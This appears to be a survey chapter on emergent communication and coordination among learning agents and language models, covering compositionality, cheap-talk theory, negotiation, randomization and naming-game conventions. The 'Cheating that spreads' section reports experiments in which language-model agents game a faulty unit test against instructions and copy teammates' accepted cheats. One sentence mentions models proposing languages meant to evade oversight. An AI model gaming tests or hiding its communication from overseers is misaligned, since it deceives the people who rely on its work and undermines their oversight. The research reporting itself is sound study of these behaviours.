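It would be natural to think that agents can describe new combinations, such as a blue circle after training on blue triangles and red circles, only if their code has separate parts for colour and shape. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, tested this with objects that had two to four attributes. They withheld 10% of the combinations from training and measured how compositional each code was. One of their measures, positional disentanglement, is

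D = (1/L) Σⱼ [I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂)] / H(sⱼ).

Here L is the message length and sⱼ is the symbol in position j. For each position, a₁ is the attribute the symbol gives the most information about, and a₂ is the attribute it gives the second most information about. D is 1 if every position gives complete information about one attribute and none about any other. It is close to 0 if each position gives about as much information about a second attribute as about the first.

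Agents trained on a large enough variety of objects handled new combinations almost perfectly, but their accuracy was nearly unrelated to how structured their codes were. Chaabouni and colleagues found a significant correlation between the two in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new combinations had D values ranging from 0.02 to 0.72. Structure did help when it appeared. Among codes with D above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations.

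One code from that setting used three-symbol messages and had a D of 0.70. To see what each symbol did, the researchers kept it in place and shuffled the other two. The third symbol alone let the listener name one attribute 89% of the time, and the second alone let it name the other 68% of the time. The first symbol alone had success rates of only 1% and 3%, but adding it to either of the others raised accuracy on the matching attribute to 100%, because it settled the cases they left ambiguous. Someone who had decoded only the second and third symbols would understand most messages but not know which ones they were misreading.

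Chaabouni and colleagues also trained new listeners on existing codes. The listeners learned more compositional codes faster, with a correlation of 0.87 for listeners of the original design and 0.35 for a different type of network. Kharitonov and Baroni's *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) disputed that this holds in general, using handwritten codes to show that networks can learn a non-compositional code as fast as a compositional one or faster, depending on the task. Structure more clearly helps people, and Chaabouni and colleagues themselves found the most entangled codes hard to analyse. An agent's success in new situations is therefore poor evidence that a person could read its messages.

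### New learners and language models

These early experiments used small networks with no prior knowledge of language. Later work has looked for conditions that produce more structure. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) reports that periodically resetting the agents, to imitate the turnover of generations, leads to compositional codes that new networks learn more easily. Resetting favors learnable codes because new agents must keep learning the code from old ones, whereas two permanent partners can keep any code that works. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) likewise attributes the emergence of conventions to this kind of transmission.

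*GlossoGen* (2026) describes a 2025 study that found similar results with large language models. The models played reference games over many rounds and passed their languages on. The languages developed structure that helped the models communicate new meanings, and transmission favoured the ones that were easy to learn.

Language models are trained on a great deal of human language, which might keep their codes readable. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this training also makes it hard for them to create an entirely new code. It uses a referential game with pictures of flags and scores each message by whether the other model finds the right flag, so the experimenters can study codes they can't read. The possibilities it considers include that models will coin new words when communication is tightly restricted,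 and that they can devise a code more efficient than natural language when asked to.

In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), one model reviews scored games and proposes new prompts for the models playing them, whose internal parameters never change. Anything the players learn about their code must therefore be in text that a person can read, though it may be hard to follow. The same paper describes earlier language-model agents that usually relied on lookup tables, much like Kottur and colleagues' agents with 64 symbols. The language-model agents' codes changed with the design of their memory, which *From Signals to Structure* (2026) also treats as a main cause of the codes that emerge. Language models on an open social platform have proposed their own languages, including codes that save tokens and codes meant to evade oversight.

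Two agents can learn to coordinate while interpreting their signals differently. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), this can happen when the sender and receiver act in separate environments and always receive the same reward, but the sender never learns which action the receiver took. One agent's interpretation of a signal would then give an incomplete account of what the signal does.

### Why conflicting interests make messages vague

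A speaker may gain by misleading a listener whose interests differ from its own. Economists call communication "cheap talk" if messages don't directly reduce the sender's payoff, don't commit the sender to anything and can't be verified. The standard theory comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Their best-known example fits a department that knows what its project needs and a finance office that must set the budget. The need, m, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The office chooses a budget y and wants it to equal m, while the department wants a budget that is higher by a fixed bias, b. Their payoffs are

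office: −(y − m)² and department: −(y − m − b)².

Let b be 0.1. An exact report can't be trusted, because if the office believed every figure, a department that needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6. A rough report can work. Suppose the department says "low" when its need is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The office's best budgets are then the midpoints of the two ranges, c/2 and (1 + c)/2. A department exactly at the cutoff must like both budgets equally, so the budget it wants, c + b, has to lie halfway between them:

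c + b = ½ [c/2 + (1 + c)/2], so c = 1/2 − 2b = 0.3.

The office therefore grants 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A department that needs 0.25 would like 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. Exaggeration made the exact report unreliable, but with only two messages the department would have to exaggerate too much to benefit.

By the same reasoning, N different messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) < 1. Three messages are possible only if b is below 1/12, and if b is 1/4 or more, the department can't credibly communicate anything. The table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the budget and the need.

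| Bias b | Number of messages | Information about the need, in bits | Office's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 2.55 | 0.057 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 1.40 | 0.126 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.176 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 | 0.289 |

Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds. Under further assumptions, the listener does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

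A speaker can be vague without choosing its messages at random. In the budget example, conflict reduces what the department's message reveals about its need to less than one bit, but anyone who knows the need can still predict the message with certainty.

The theory gives an upper limit on communication, but agents may not reach it. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to send informative ones, and if the messages are uninformative, the listener has no reason to pay attention. This equilibrium exists at any bias, including zero, so two learning agents can get stuck in it even when both would gain from communicating.

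### Selfish negotiators and partial competition

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent saw only its own values for the items. The agents took turns making proposals, and either could end the game by accepting the other's latest one. If time ran out first, both got nothing. Selfish agents each earned the value of the items they received, while prosocial agents shared a common payoff equal to the sum of both agents' values.

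The researchers opened or closed two channels. The proposal channel showed each agent the other's proposal, which was binding if accepted. When this channel was closed, the agents still made proposals but could not see each other's. The other channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols, which were not binding. The table gives the agents' combined reward as a share of the maximum.

| Agents | No channel | Symbols only | Proposals and symbols |
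|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

When selfish agents had only symbols to communicate with, they gained nothing from them, mostly repeated a single one, and took turns at random claiming all the items. Seeing binding proposals helped them learn to compromise. Prosocial agents used the symbols to reach nearly the best possible division.

Cao and colleagues then trained a separate program to guess the agents' private values from their messages. It was right 81% of the time for the prosocial agent that moved second, compared with 20% for guesses made without any messages. It was right only 26% of the time for the prosocial agent that moved first, because that agent's messages carried almost no information. The prosocial agents had settled into the roles of speaker and listener, although the game gave them the same task. For selfish agents,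 the program's accuracy was 21% and 25%.

The shared reward made the messages informative, but it did not lead different agents to use the same code. In another experiment, five prosocial agents each learned to negotiate with the same partner. The frequencies of symbol pairs in their messages were almost unrelated across agents, with correlations between about −0.23 and 0.27.

Cao and colleagues took the selfish agents' silence as support for Crawford and Sobel's theory and for the view that language needs cooperation. The silence fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because the theory rules out communication only when interests diverge far enough, and the negotiation game has no single bias to compare with that threshold. The agents might also have been stuck in the silent equilibrium.

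In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021) tested the theory more directly by varying how much the agents' interests conflict. The speaker and listener each have a target on a circle, and the bias is the distance between the two targets. If each agent's loss is proportional to the distance between the listener's choice and that agent's target, the agents have identical interests when the bias is zero, and the game is zero-sum when the targets are on opposite sides of the circle. In the zero-sum case, any move towards one target is an equal move away from the other.

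Noukhovitch and colleagues found that agents communicated in proportion to how far their interests agreed, and that ordinary learning algorithms were enough for communication under partial competition. This matches the direction of Crawford and Sobel's result. After slightly changing the negotiation game, they also got competitive agents to communicate in it. They concluded that communication emerges in that game only if both agents benefit, so selfish rewards do not rule it out. There is less evidence about fully competitive settings, and the survey *Emergent Language* (2024) notes that studies of them are rare.

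### Rival teams

Agents that share a reward can also compete as a team against other teams. Liang and colleagues had two teams, each with a questioner and an answerer, play Kottur and colleagues' game. They tried three kinds of rivalry, separately and together. In the first, a team that answered wrongly while the other was right lost ten times as much as when both were wrong. In the second, a team could overhear the other's conversation, and in the third, it could see the other's task. During testing, each team worked alone.

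| Training | Winning team, new objects | Losing team, new objects |
|---|---|---|
| One team | 45.6% | None |
| Two independent teams | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Larger penalty for losing | 68.5% | 43.8% |
| Overhearing | 65.7% | 23.1% |
| Larger penalty and overhearing | 78.3% | 28.3% |

The reported improvement, from 45.6% to 78.3%, comes partly from counting only the winning team. A fairer comparison, with the better of two independent teams, shows a gain of about 20 points. When both teams are averaged, the gain is only about 5 points, from 48% to 53%. Results also varied widely across the ten runs.

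The two teams' goals were not really opposed. A team that answered correctly earned the same whether or not its rival failed, so a successful team had nothing to gain from hiding its messages or misleading the eavesdroppers. Noukhovitch and colleagues object that the agents who talk to each other in this experiment are cooperating. The result shows that rivalry between teams can improve a code that teammates share, which is different from communication between opponents.

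It is also weak evidence about readability. The codes in the main comparison had the same kind of structure as Kottur and colleagues' most readable one, but the agents also had the same restrictions as in that earlier work, with three question symbols, four answer symbols and no memory for the answerer. When the agents had 64 symbols each, the winning teams' accuracy fell to 47.5%, and agents with large alphabets tended to memorize a symbol for each whole combination, such as one for a green circle and another for a green square. Liang and colleagues did not ask people to interpret any of the codes.

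### Messages that the listener ignores

To measure communication, Liang and colleagues calculated how much an agent's message revealed about its own action and about the other agent's. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) had shown in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that such measures can mislead. The paper distinguishes positive signalling, in which an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or will do, from positive listening, in which the messages change another agent's behaviour.

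Lowe and colleagues had two agents with partly shared interests exchange messages and then act simultaneously in games with random payoffs that both could see. They measured signalling by the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. In the smallest games, one agent clearly seemed to announce its plans. The researchers then made communication impossible by replacing every message with a random one before it arrived.

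| Training | Signalling score, 2 actions | Signalling score, 4 actions | Signalling score, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The signalling scores hardly changed. Each agent used the same network layers to choose its message and its action, and those layers had learned to sort situations by the action each called for. Even an untrained output attached to those layers therefore produced messages that matched the actions. The match almost disappeared when each agent used separate networks for messages and actions.

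To test whether messages affected the receiver, Lowe and colleagues changed the message, kept everything else the same, and checked whether the receiver's action probabilities changed. The message had almost no effect 89.3% of the time in games with two actions and 99.9% of the time in games with eight. The receiver could already predict the other agent about as well from the payoffs as from the message.

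A score that compares messages with the receiver's actions across many games can have the opposite problem and miss real listening. If the right response to a message depends on each game's payoffs, the responses may average out across games, and a receiver that always listens can score zero. This matters less for Liang and colleagues' result, because their questioner never saw the object and could not have answered well without listening.

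An outside observer who could not see the payoffs in Lowe and colleagues' games could have used an agent's messages to help predict its next action, even though the agent receiving them almost completely ignored them.

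## Language models asked to randomize, to coordinate and to form conventions

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. A user can then put the model in a competitive or cooperative game by describing the game in a prompt. In the experiments below, the conflict or shared reward existed only in the prompt, and the models had no practice at the game beforehand.

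A language model should be able to randomize easily, because at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

### Near-certain choices where a coin toss would be safer

Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six models on a version of matching pennies in which one player gets an extra prize for matching on one side. The players are Row and Column, u is a base prize such as $100, and k sets the size of the extra prize.

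| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | Row gets ku, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
| Row plays bottom | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

As with the sponsor's prize in the earlier example, raising k changes only the other player's equilibrium mix. Row should play top half the time whatever k is, and Column should play left with probability 1/k. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8 and started a new conversation for every decision. The prizes were hypothetical, and Foster did not mention randomizing in the prompt or tell the models to maximize their earnings.

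The models favored the action that could win them the larger prize. When they reasoned before answering and k was 8, all six played top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. The economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, who introduced the game in 2001, found that their human subjects did so 96% of the time. A player who chooses top 97.5% of the time leaves an opponent with 0.17 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit under the equilibrium strategy.

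The models seemed to do much better at k = 2 because Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the actions, which brought both actions close to 50%. Gemma 4, as Row, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies. Its next choice would therefore be fully predictable from the prompt, though someone who saw only the pooled results would have one bit of uncertainty about it.

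Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning and found that all 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 calculated the equilibrium correctly but then argued for a single action instead of randomizing. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one," and picked top. Choosing one action is defensible for a single decision, because every action in an equilibrium mix has the same expected payoff. But every copy of the model reasons alike, so an opponent who has studied one copy can predict what the others will do.

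### A random-number tool

A model might choose the wrong odds, or choose the right odds but fail to follow them. To tell these failures apart, Foster also gave the models a task without an opponent, in which the prompt stated the probability of each letter. When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned, four of the six always picked the more likely letter, and the other two almost always did.

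Letting the models see their earlier choices brought the totals close to the stated odds but did not make the choices random. With stated odds of 50–50, five models switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter. An observer could usually predict the next choice by guessing that the model would switch letters, a pattern that letter counts alone would not reveal. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that play can come close to equilibrium frequencies and still be systematically exploitable.

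Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table gives the average error in percentage points and how much an opponent could gain over its equilibrium payoff by learning the patterns in half of a model's replies and playing against the other half.

| Model | Error with stated odds: no tool / tool | Error in the game: no tool / tool | Opponent's gain: no tool / tool |
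|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 / 2.1 | 17.3 / 2.2 | 25.8% / −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 / 2.7 | 19.5 / 4.8 | 23.6% / 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 / 3.0 | 17.1 / 12.0 | 15.9% / 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 / 1.4 | 22.2 / 8.5 | 21.5% / 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 / 0.9 | 18.5 / 19.1 | 24.1% / 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 / 1.0 | 25.2 / 5.4 | 56.2% / 13.7% |

With the tool, all six models followed the stated odds about as closely as chance allows. In the game, they could choose whether to use it. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7% when k was larger, so the tool did not help where Gemma 4's play was most lopsided. Opponents could still gain about 4% to 14% against four of the models. Against Haiku and Luna, the gains were too small to distinguish from zero.

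How much an opponent can gain from a player's predictability depends on which action the player favors. If Row always plays top, Column can earn 2u instead of 1.5u by playing right, a gain of a third. If Column always plays right when k is 8, as Gemini did without the tool, Row can earn 2u instead of 1.875u, a gain of only 7%. Row could gain far more against Nemotron, which as Column chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies. A Row player who knew that left was listed first could win the large prize of 8u nearly every time.

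Raising the temperature did not solve the problem either, because it moves choices toward 50–50 even when the correct odds are different. For Column at k = 8, the equilibrium share of left is 12.5%, but Gemma 4 answering without reasoning chose left 28.1% of the time at the lowest temperature and 31.7% at the highest temperature Foster kept.

### Equilibrium quality without the mix

In other games, a language model can play without randomizing and lose little. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new two-player betting games, so that models could not have memorized the solutions. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches on 50 of these games. The researchers could calculate an exact equilibrium for 27 of the games, and ten models then played against the equilibrium strategies.

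The five strongest models broke even, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played at equilibrium quality almost everywhere the researchers could measure, with 99.1% of its decisions as good as the best available. But the models typically did not randomize as the equilibrium strategy does, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation.

As in Ganzfried and colleagues' tests of purified poker strategies, a model that does well against an equilibrium opponent may still be vulnerable to one that exploits its habits. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore also calculated how much a best-responding opponent could gain, which was about 0.06 chips per deal against the strongest group of models and 0.13 against the weakest. The calculation assumes that the models' other moves follow the equilibrium, so it probably understates the gain against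 their actual play.

Even so, the low figure is plausible. In Kuhn poker an optimal player needs to mix in as few as 3 of 12 information sets, and most decisions in a betting game have one clearly best action. Foster's game is a single decision that requires mixing, so a failure to mix affects the whole game.

Shadarevian and colleagues also measured how much a language model gains when it can predict its opponent. The models played against fixed programs, sometimes with a description of the program's strategy in the prompt. The description raised their winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game. On five solved games, it moved GPT-5.4 from 81% of the way between the worst and best possible responses to essentially the best. In the main tournament, each match was a single deal and the models had no memory of earlier matches, so they could not learn an opponent's habits by playing.

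### Opposite codes that both seem natural

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models from different developers can coordinate without having interacted before. They used nine small games and told the models in the prompt that they would play with independently developed partners. One game was a version of Cat and Dog in which revealing the pet guarantees 5 points and guessing from a signal either earns or loses 10.

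In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured either code, then chose "light on" for a cat. GPT-5.2 called "light on = dog" the "natural convention". Gemini used its code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself but badly with other models.

Other models had no code. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so an observer could predict this action with certainty but learn nothing from it about the pet. GPT-5.2 revealed the pet about 75% of the time and otherwise did the same as these three models.

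Hayler and colleagues then told the models that their partner was an identical copy. A model with a consistent idea of the natural code could have used this to score 10 every time. Instead, the models behaved as if they shared a code with their copy when they had none. GPT-5.2 almost always turned the light on for either animal and revealed the pet in only about 5% of cases. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, revealed a dog about half of the time, down from more than 95% without this information.

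Irrelevant wording also changed how the models played. The GPT models revealed the pet more often when the signals were a red and a blue light than when they were a light that was on or off, although the payoffs were the same. When the researchers asked models to write programs to play the game, many of the programs relied on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" and "off" before "on". But some models put "on" first, so their programs matched the signals to the animals the opposite way. A program that worked from a German description might also reverse the animals, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

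Shared associations sometimes help models coordinate. In a small game with two equally good codes and a safe alternative, the programs converged on the same alphabetical code and scored almost perfectly. A standard method for zero-shot coordination would have ignored the names and taken the safe option for fewer points. In another game, agents could coordinate on a lever worth slightly more than the rest or on one marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both models had chosen it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward.

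### Principles that developers could share

Hayler and colleagues propose a language-model counterpart to Other-Play and off-belief learning. Their "coordination-friendly definition" is a short text of general principles that every developer would put in the prompt.

The handwritten version tells the agent to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether another equivalent code could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two symmetric players could swap roles. In Cat and Dog, this rules out using the light and leaves the option of revealing the pet.

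The table shows how often pairs of copies failed to coordinate. Tiny Hanabi is a two-card signalling game. In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast: without / with principles | GPT-5.2: without / with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% / 0% | 9% / 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% / 5% | 10% / 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi with two equally good codes | 21% / 3% | 20% / 13% |
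| Brittle Bridge | 14% / 30% | 10% / 10% |

With the principles in the prompt, failures became rarer in six of the nine games for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. The effect on Cat and Dog was even clearer in mixed pairs. All 16 pairings of four models scored 5 with the principles, while the averages without them ranged from −1 to 7. Each pairing played only five games, but the results with the principles did not vary. Showing the models examples of good coordination in other games helped much less reliably.

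The principles can also prevent useful conventions. In a ten-round game similar to Cat and Dog, agents can establish a code in the early rounds and use it for the rest. Grok averaged 95.8 points without the principles and 50 with them, because with them it took the safe 5 points every round. In Brittle Bridge, the instruction to avoid arbitrary roles left each agent waiting for the other to go first.

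Hayler and colleagues also had a language model search for better wording. It produced a shorter instruction to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner. Grok did better with this instruction than with the handwritten text, but neither text improved scores in a reduced version of Hanabi.

### Conventions without a leader

Agents that meet repeatedly can settle on a convention by trial and error. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In the main version, a group consists of 24 copies of one language model. At each step, two random members each choose one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five interactions but doesn't include the fact that the agent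 belongs to a group.

With each of the four models, groups reached a convention that every member used, and with three of them this happened by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also converged, as did groups choosing among 26 letters. No agent led the process or had an incentive to make the whole group agree.

Some of the ten letters won much more often than others, although all were equally good and one might expect each to win a tenth of the time. The favourites differed between models. The researchers shuffled the list for every agent at every step, so its order could not explain the uneven results.

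Sometimes the group's preference came from its members' individual preferences. When the whole alphabet was available, single agents overwhelmingly chose A and the group did too. But a group could also favour a letter that its members did not favour individually. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. On average they had no clear preference in the second interaction either, but in the third they picked M 56.3% of the time.

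The difference arose from how agents reacted to particular histories. An agent that had played M against Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Asymmetries like this make M more common, so agents succeed with M more often, and an agent that has just succeeded with a letter nearly always repeats it. Testing single agents without any history would not reveal that the group would favour M.

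Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents, which always used the other letter. In earlier laboratory experiments with people, the share of committed participants needed was about 25%. Among the language models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. The letter that groups favoured was harder to displace, and Llama 3.1 groups that started with a consensus on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. The figures for Llama 3 and Llama 2 are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 groups were larger and had shorter memories, but the share needed also varied within one model, so there is no single critical share.

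### Memorized, built in or learned from each other

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the naming game has a long literature, so the models might have recognized the game from their training data and reproduced the known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the naming-game researchers, answered that contamination is a real concern but does not rule out genuine group dynamics. It cited the collective bias and the effect of committed minorities as further results of those dynamics.

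Models can recognize a game. In one version of matching pennies, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of the reasoning that Foster searched, but recognizing the experiment did not make it play the equilibrium. In the naming game, recognition might explain why agents try to agree. It is a less plausible explanation for why groups of Llama 3.1 agents prefer M to Q, since nothing in the published results singles out M.

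Some later results are better explained by copies of a model starting with the same habit. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) ran the naming game with newer models and found that six of them reached a convention at the earliest point the test could detect. For the five whose full records were available, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list. By chance, they would have matched one time in ten. The result confirms that groups of copies agree quickly, but it is not evidence that they negotiate a convention, because these agents did not need to learn from one another. The benchmark also describes a case in which six committed agents among 24 completely overturned a convention in 162 interactions. Those six were 25% of the group, the same share seen in people.

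Larger groups can be easier to forecast than small ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that interaction can strengthen the biases of individual agents, override them or create new ones, and that the effect of group size differs between models. But above a critical size, the simulations matched a deterministic calculation of which convention a group would adopt from a given starting point. Chance events that could change a small group's choice tend to average out in a large one. An observer who has measured how agents respond to each history could therefore predict a large group's choice, even though tests of isolated agents would not reveal it.

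*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion as more of its group held it. In groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias toward one opinion tended to weaken.

### Cheating that spreads

Language-model agents also follow one another when they gain nothing by agreeing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents that wrote such code to pass the faulty test were counted as cheating. In some conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates'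 code, which in most cases also showed whether the system had accepted it.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer checked and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Network of 256 agents, no neighbour cheated | 2% |
| Network of 256 agents, at least one neighbour cheated | 44% |

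The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In most of them, Vaid planted the first cheat, so only the record differed between the agents being compared. The network figures are weaker evidence of copying because, after the first round, chance and earlier events determined which agents had cheating neighbours.

An agent that cheats 7% of the time and one that cheats 94% of the time are about equally predictable to someone who knows the rate, with entropies of 0.37 and 0.33 bits. But a tester who had seen agents only when they worked alone would expect a rate of 7%, and would face an average surprise of 3.6 bits when the agents saw a teammate's cheat accepted and cheated 94% of the time. Nearly all of that surprise comes from the tester's wrong expectation rather than from irregular behavior by the agents.

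The label on the earlier cheat strongly affected how often agents copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. But the record also showed agents a method that worked, and most copied it even when the label said it had failed. A warning in the team chat was effective before the system accepted the cheat but much less so afterwards. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% if the system had accepted it.

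The habit of cheating lasted only under some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%) than those that had started with an empty record (32%). When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated on the second problem.

Copying a cheat resembles a convention in that an early event, here a single accepted submission, can determine what most of the group does later. It is not a convention in Lewis's sense, because an agent gains nothing from making the same choice as its teammates.

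### Prompt, post-training and size

The models' choices were too regular in Foster's game, which rewards randomness, and too arbitrary in Cat and Dog, which rewards agreement. This fits neither of the common beliefs, because describing a conflict did not make the models hard to anticipate and describing a shared reward did not make their signals easy to read. The wording of the prompt, post-training and model size could all have contributed.

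The evidence is clearest for the prompt, because researchers can change it without changing the model. GPT-5.2 switched from revealing the pet to signalling when given a short statement about its partner. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, although they had no teammate's work to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

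Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, found that an explicit hint can also encourage randomness, at least in some models. Each player had seven horses of different speeds and raced each one once, and choosing at random among the remaining horses was an equilibrium. The software supplied a random choice every round, so a model only had to decide whether to use it. When the prompt said that random play was the equilibrium, stronger models such as GPT-4.1 accepted the random choice more often, while weaker ones such as GPT-4.1 mini kept making their own choices. Against weaker opponents, the stronger models stopped randomizing and exploited their opponents' habits, which was the better strategy. Each pair played only ten tournaments per prompt, so the differences between individual models are uncertain.

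Post-training appears to make a model's answers less varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to stand in for survey respondents, whose answers should vary from person to person. Models trained to follow instructions kept giving the same answer. They did worse than versions without that training in every model family where the researchers could compare the two, and the gap widened with each stage of post-training. More training on ordinary text did not change the gap, which suggests that instruction training in particular is responsible. The same models could accurately describe the full distribution when asked for it in one reply, much as Foster's models could calculate an equilibrium they did not play.

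Post-training probably doesn't explain everything, since Ashery and colleagues report that their naming-game results also hold for models without such fine-tuning. It may still account for some differences between developers. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 a teammate's accepted cheat, the model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, and Vaid suggests alignment training as a partial explanation. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) saw the reverse with other versions, as Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

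Size and general ability have no consistent effect. Stronger models came closer to equilibrium results in Shadarevian and colleagues' betting games. But in Cat and Dog, the small Qwen3-14B chose the safe option far more reliably than the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the pet far less often than GPT-5.2. More reasoning didn't help consistently either. It raised Claude Opus 5's rate of revealing the pet from 0% at the lowest setting to 74% at the highest, but lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often acted as if there were a shared convention when there was none.

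In mixed groups, the more capable model's convention seems to win. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games in seven model families, each game combining models from the same family, and the stronger model's preferred name took over. The proposed explanation is that language models repeat whatever is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. It is not yet known whether testing each model on its own could show in advance whose convention the group will adopt.

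## Agents whose goals partly agree and partly conflict

A player with both allies and rivals wants only its allies to be able to predict its actions. This is difficult when both groups see the same action. Designers can reward an agent for revealing or hiding its goal, and teammates can use secrets their opponents don't know. In the board game Diplomacy, where alliances keep changing, agents have done best with people by staying close to how people play.

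### Rewarding an agent for revealing or hiding its goal

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent, Alice, who knows which of two goals pays off in the current game. A second agent, Bob, has to infer the goal by watching her. Alice maximizes

expected reward + β · I(A; G | S),

where G is the goal, A is her action and S is the situation that both can see. The mutual information I(A; G | S) is how much her action reveals about the goal. If β is positive, Alice earns extra for revealing the goal. If it is negative, she pays a penalty for revealing it.

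Bob does not need to take part in Alice's training, because her own policy determines the information:

I(A; G | S) = E[KL(π_g ‖ π₀)].

Here π_g is her policy for goal g, and π₀ is the average of her policies over all goals, the policy Bob should expect if he does not know the goal.

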